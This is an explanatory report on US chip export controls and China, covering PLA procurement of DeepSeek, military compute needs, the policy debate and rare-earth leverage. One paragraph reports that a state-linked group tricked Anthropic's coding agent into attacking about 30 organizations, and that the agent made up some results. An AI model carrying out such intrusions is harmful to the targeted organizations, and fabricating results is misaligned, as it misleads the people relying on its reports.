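The best public evidence of Chinese military use comes from procurement notices, patents and research papers. Reuters reviewed hundreds of these in October 2025 and found about a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A US State Department official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry.

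In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products described. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, which may differ from what it uses.

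Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, studied several hundred PLA tenders and told Reuters that the Chinese military increasingly looked for contractors that used only Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips. This partly supports what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN in July 2025, that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off. But patent applications from military and defence-linked universities mentioned Nvidia's A100 more often than Huawei's Ascend, which shows that some military researchers used Nvidia's chips anyway.

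Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. Because the hackers used an American model, they needed no advanced chips of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a small number of attacks succeeded. The agent also made up some results, so people had to check its work.

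Military tasks differ greatly in the number of chips they need:

| Task | Chips needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing targets from a drone | One small chip | A small, specialized model can run on the drone |
| Summarizing reports at a headquarters | One or a few servers | V4-Flash fits on one server with eight Ascend chips |
| Attacking a few dozen networks | Few | Britain's cyber security agency put one AI-run attempt on a test network at about £65 |
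| Watching thousands of camera and radar feeds | Many | The data arrive continuously |
| Attacking or defending thousands of networks at once | Many | Each network needs its own agents |
| Developing a new leading model | Tens of thousands for months | Experiments, training and practice answers all need chips |

Export controls on chips can do little about the first three tasks, because China already has enough hardware for them and the requirements keep falling. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford finding that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in less than two years. The controls can still limit how many operations the PLA runs at once and how soon it gets the next generation of models.

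### The dispute over the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that the controls bought the United States time and should become stricter. The House Select Committee on China has called for tighter limits on chipmaking machines and their components. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argued in a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote after DeepSeek's R1 that more efficient training made the controls more important, because a lab can do more with each chip it gets. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the policy.

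The supporters' best evidence comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the chip bans were the company's main problem, and Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double if it loses access to chips abroad. The shortage of HBM, which forced Huawei to put slower memory in half of its 2026 chips, also supports their case.

Supporters of export controls most want to tighten the rules on chipmaking machines and HBM because these determine how many chips China can make in later years. Each chip Nvidia sells to China adds a fixed amount of computing power, but a lithography scanner can help a fab make chips for a decade or longer.

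Opponents reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and has argued that China's developers would otherwise build on Nvidia's technology. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar case for selling the H20, saying the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. If China depends on Nvidia's chips and software, Washington can threaten to cut them off, but that threat weakens once Chinese developers have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips.

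Good evidence supports part of this argument. SMIC began giving Chinese toolmakers more of a chance after it lost access to American machines, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting spending from Nvidia to Chinese chips. Feedback from such customers could help Huawei improve its chips and software. But Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun, since Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

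Jin and colleagues found another possible effect on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies that programmers make of a project to change it. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese language-model projects gained an average of 143 extra forks a week per 1,000 projects, while American ones gained 12. The difference was largest around chip controls, which fits the idea that the controls push Chinese developers towards software they can run and change themselves. But this does not prove that the controls caused it, because Chinese companies were also releasing many popular open models at the time.

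Supporters of US controls respond to the claim about a protected market, with good reason, that Beijing did much of the protecting. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them and barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres. Huang's side can reply that this would have been harder without mature Huawei products, which years of US controls helped the company develop.

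### What China would have done without the controls

China wanted to make its own chips long before October 2022. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and Jin and colleagues note that the five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 both made technological self-reliance a national priority. SMIC had made its first 7 nm-class chips by summer 2022. More American sales would probably not have persuaded the government to give up this goal.

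But the United States was already putting pressure on China before 2022. It cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and added SMIC in 2020. Those actions gave China's leaders a reason to speed up their plans, so progress in early 2022 does not show what China would have done without any controls.

The larger change after 2022 was that China's advanced fabs gained a reason of their own to try Chinese machines. Without the export controls, China would probably have had the same official targets, but with more Nvidia chips, better foreign machines and less experienced domestic toolmakers. Its AI companies would be stronger today and some of its toolmakers weaker.

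How much an export ban delays China, and how much it helps Chinese suppliers, depends on the product. Chinese companies were already close enough to replace foreign etching machines within a few years, so a ban gave them customers and caused little delay. The control on EUV scanners has delayed China by many years, because China has had no access to them and still has no production machine of its own. HBM falls between the two, since CXMT is improving quickly but remains at least a generation behind.

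### Huawei's chip exports

Huawei has few chips to sell abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement within days. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of older Ascend chips to customers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, but had not completed any deals.

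An order of 3,000 chips is 0.2% of Huawei's expected output in 2026, so it would matter more as an advertisement than as a source of income. Large exports would take chips away from Chinese developers, who already cannot get enough. US pressure also deters buyers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei probably made them with US technology.

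China's open models have so far spread much further than its chips. This could change if Chinese memory production grows as planned. Customers that cannot get Nvidia chips, or fear losing them, might accept a slower chip from Huawei.

### China's leverage over Western supply

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of certain minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. These magnets go into electric cars, missiles and the motors that position wafers inside chipmaking machines.

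In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers soon ran short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. The pressure worked at least in part, and in July the United States dropped its restrictions on chip design software after China agreed to resume magnet exports.

China went further that October with rules modelled on American ones. They required a licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. In November 2025 China suspended these rules for a year as part of a trade truce in which the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule.

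China has also restricted exports of other materials. On December 3, 2024, the day after the US restricted HBM, it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Manufacturers use these metals in radar, fibre optics and some chips. China later suspended that ban too. It can also apply pressure through older chips. When the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple parts.

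These measures can do harm quickly because factories keep small stocks and a missing magnet can stop an assembly line. A shortage of AI chips takes longer to do harm, since a developer can keep using the chips it already has.

China's rare-earth leverage may also weaken as China uses it. Other countries have the ores, and a refinery is much easier to copy than an EUV scanner, although it takes years to build and must compete with low Chinese prices. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. China's restrictions had led to state money and an assured customer for an American supplier, much as US controls had for Chinese toolmakers.
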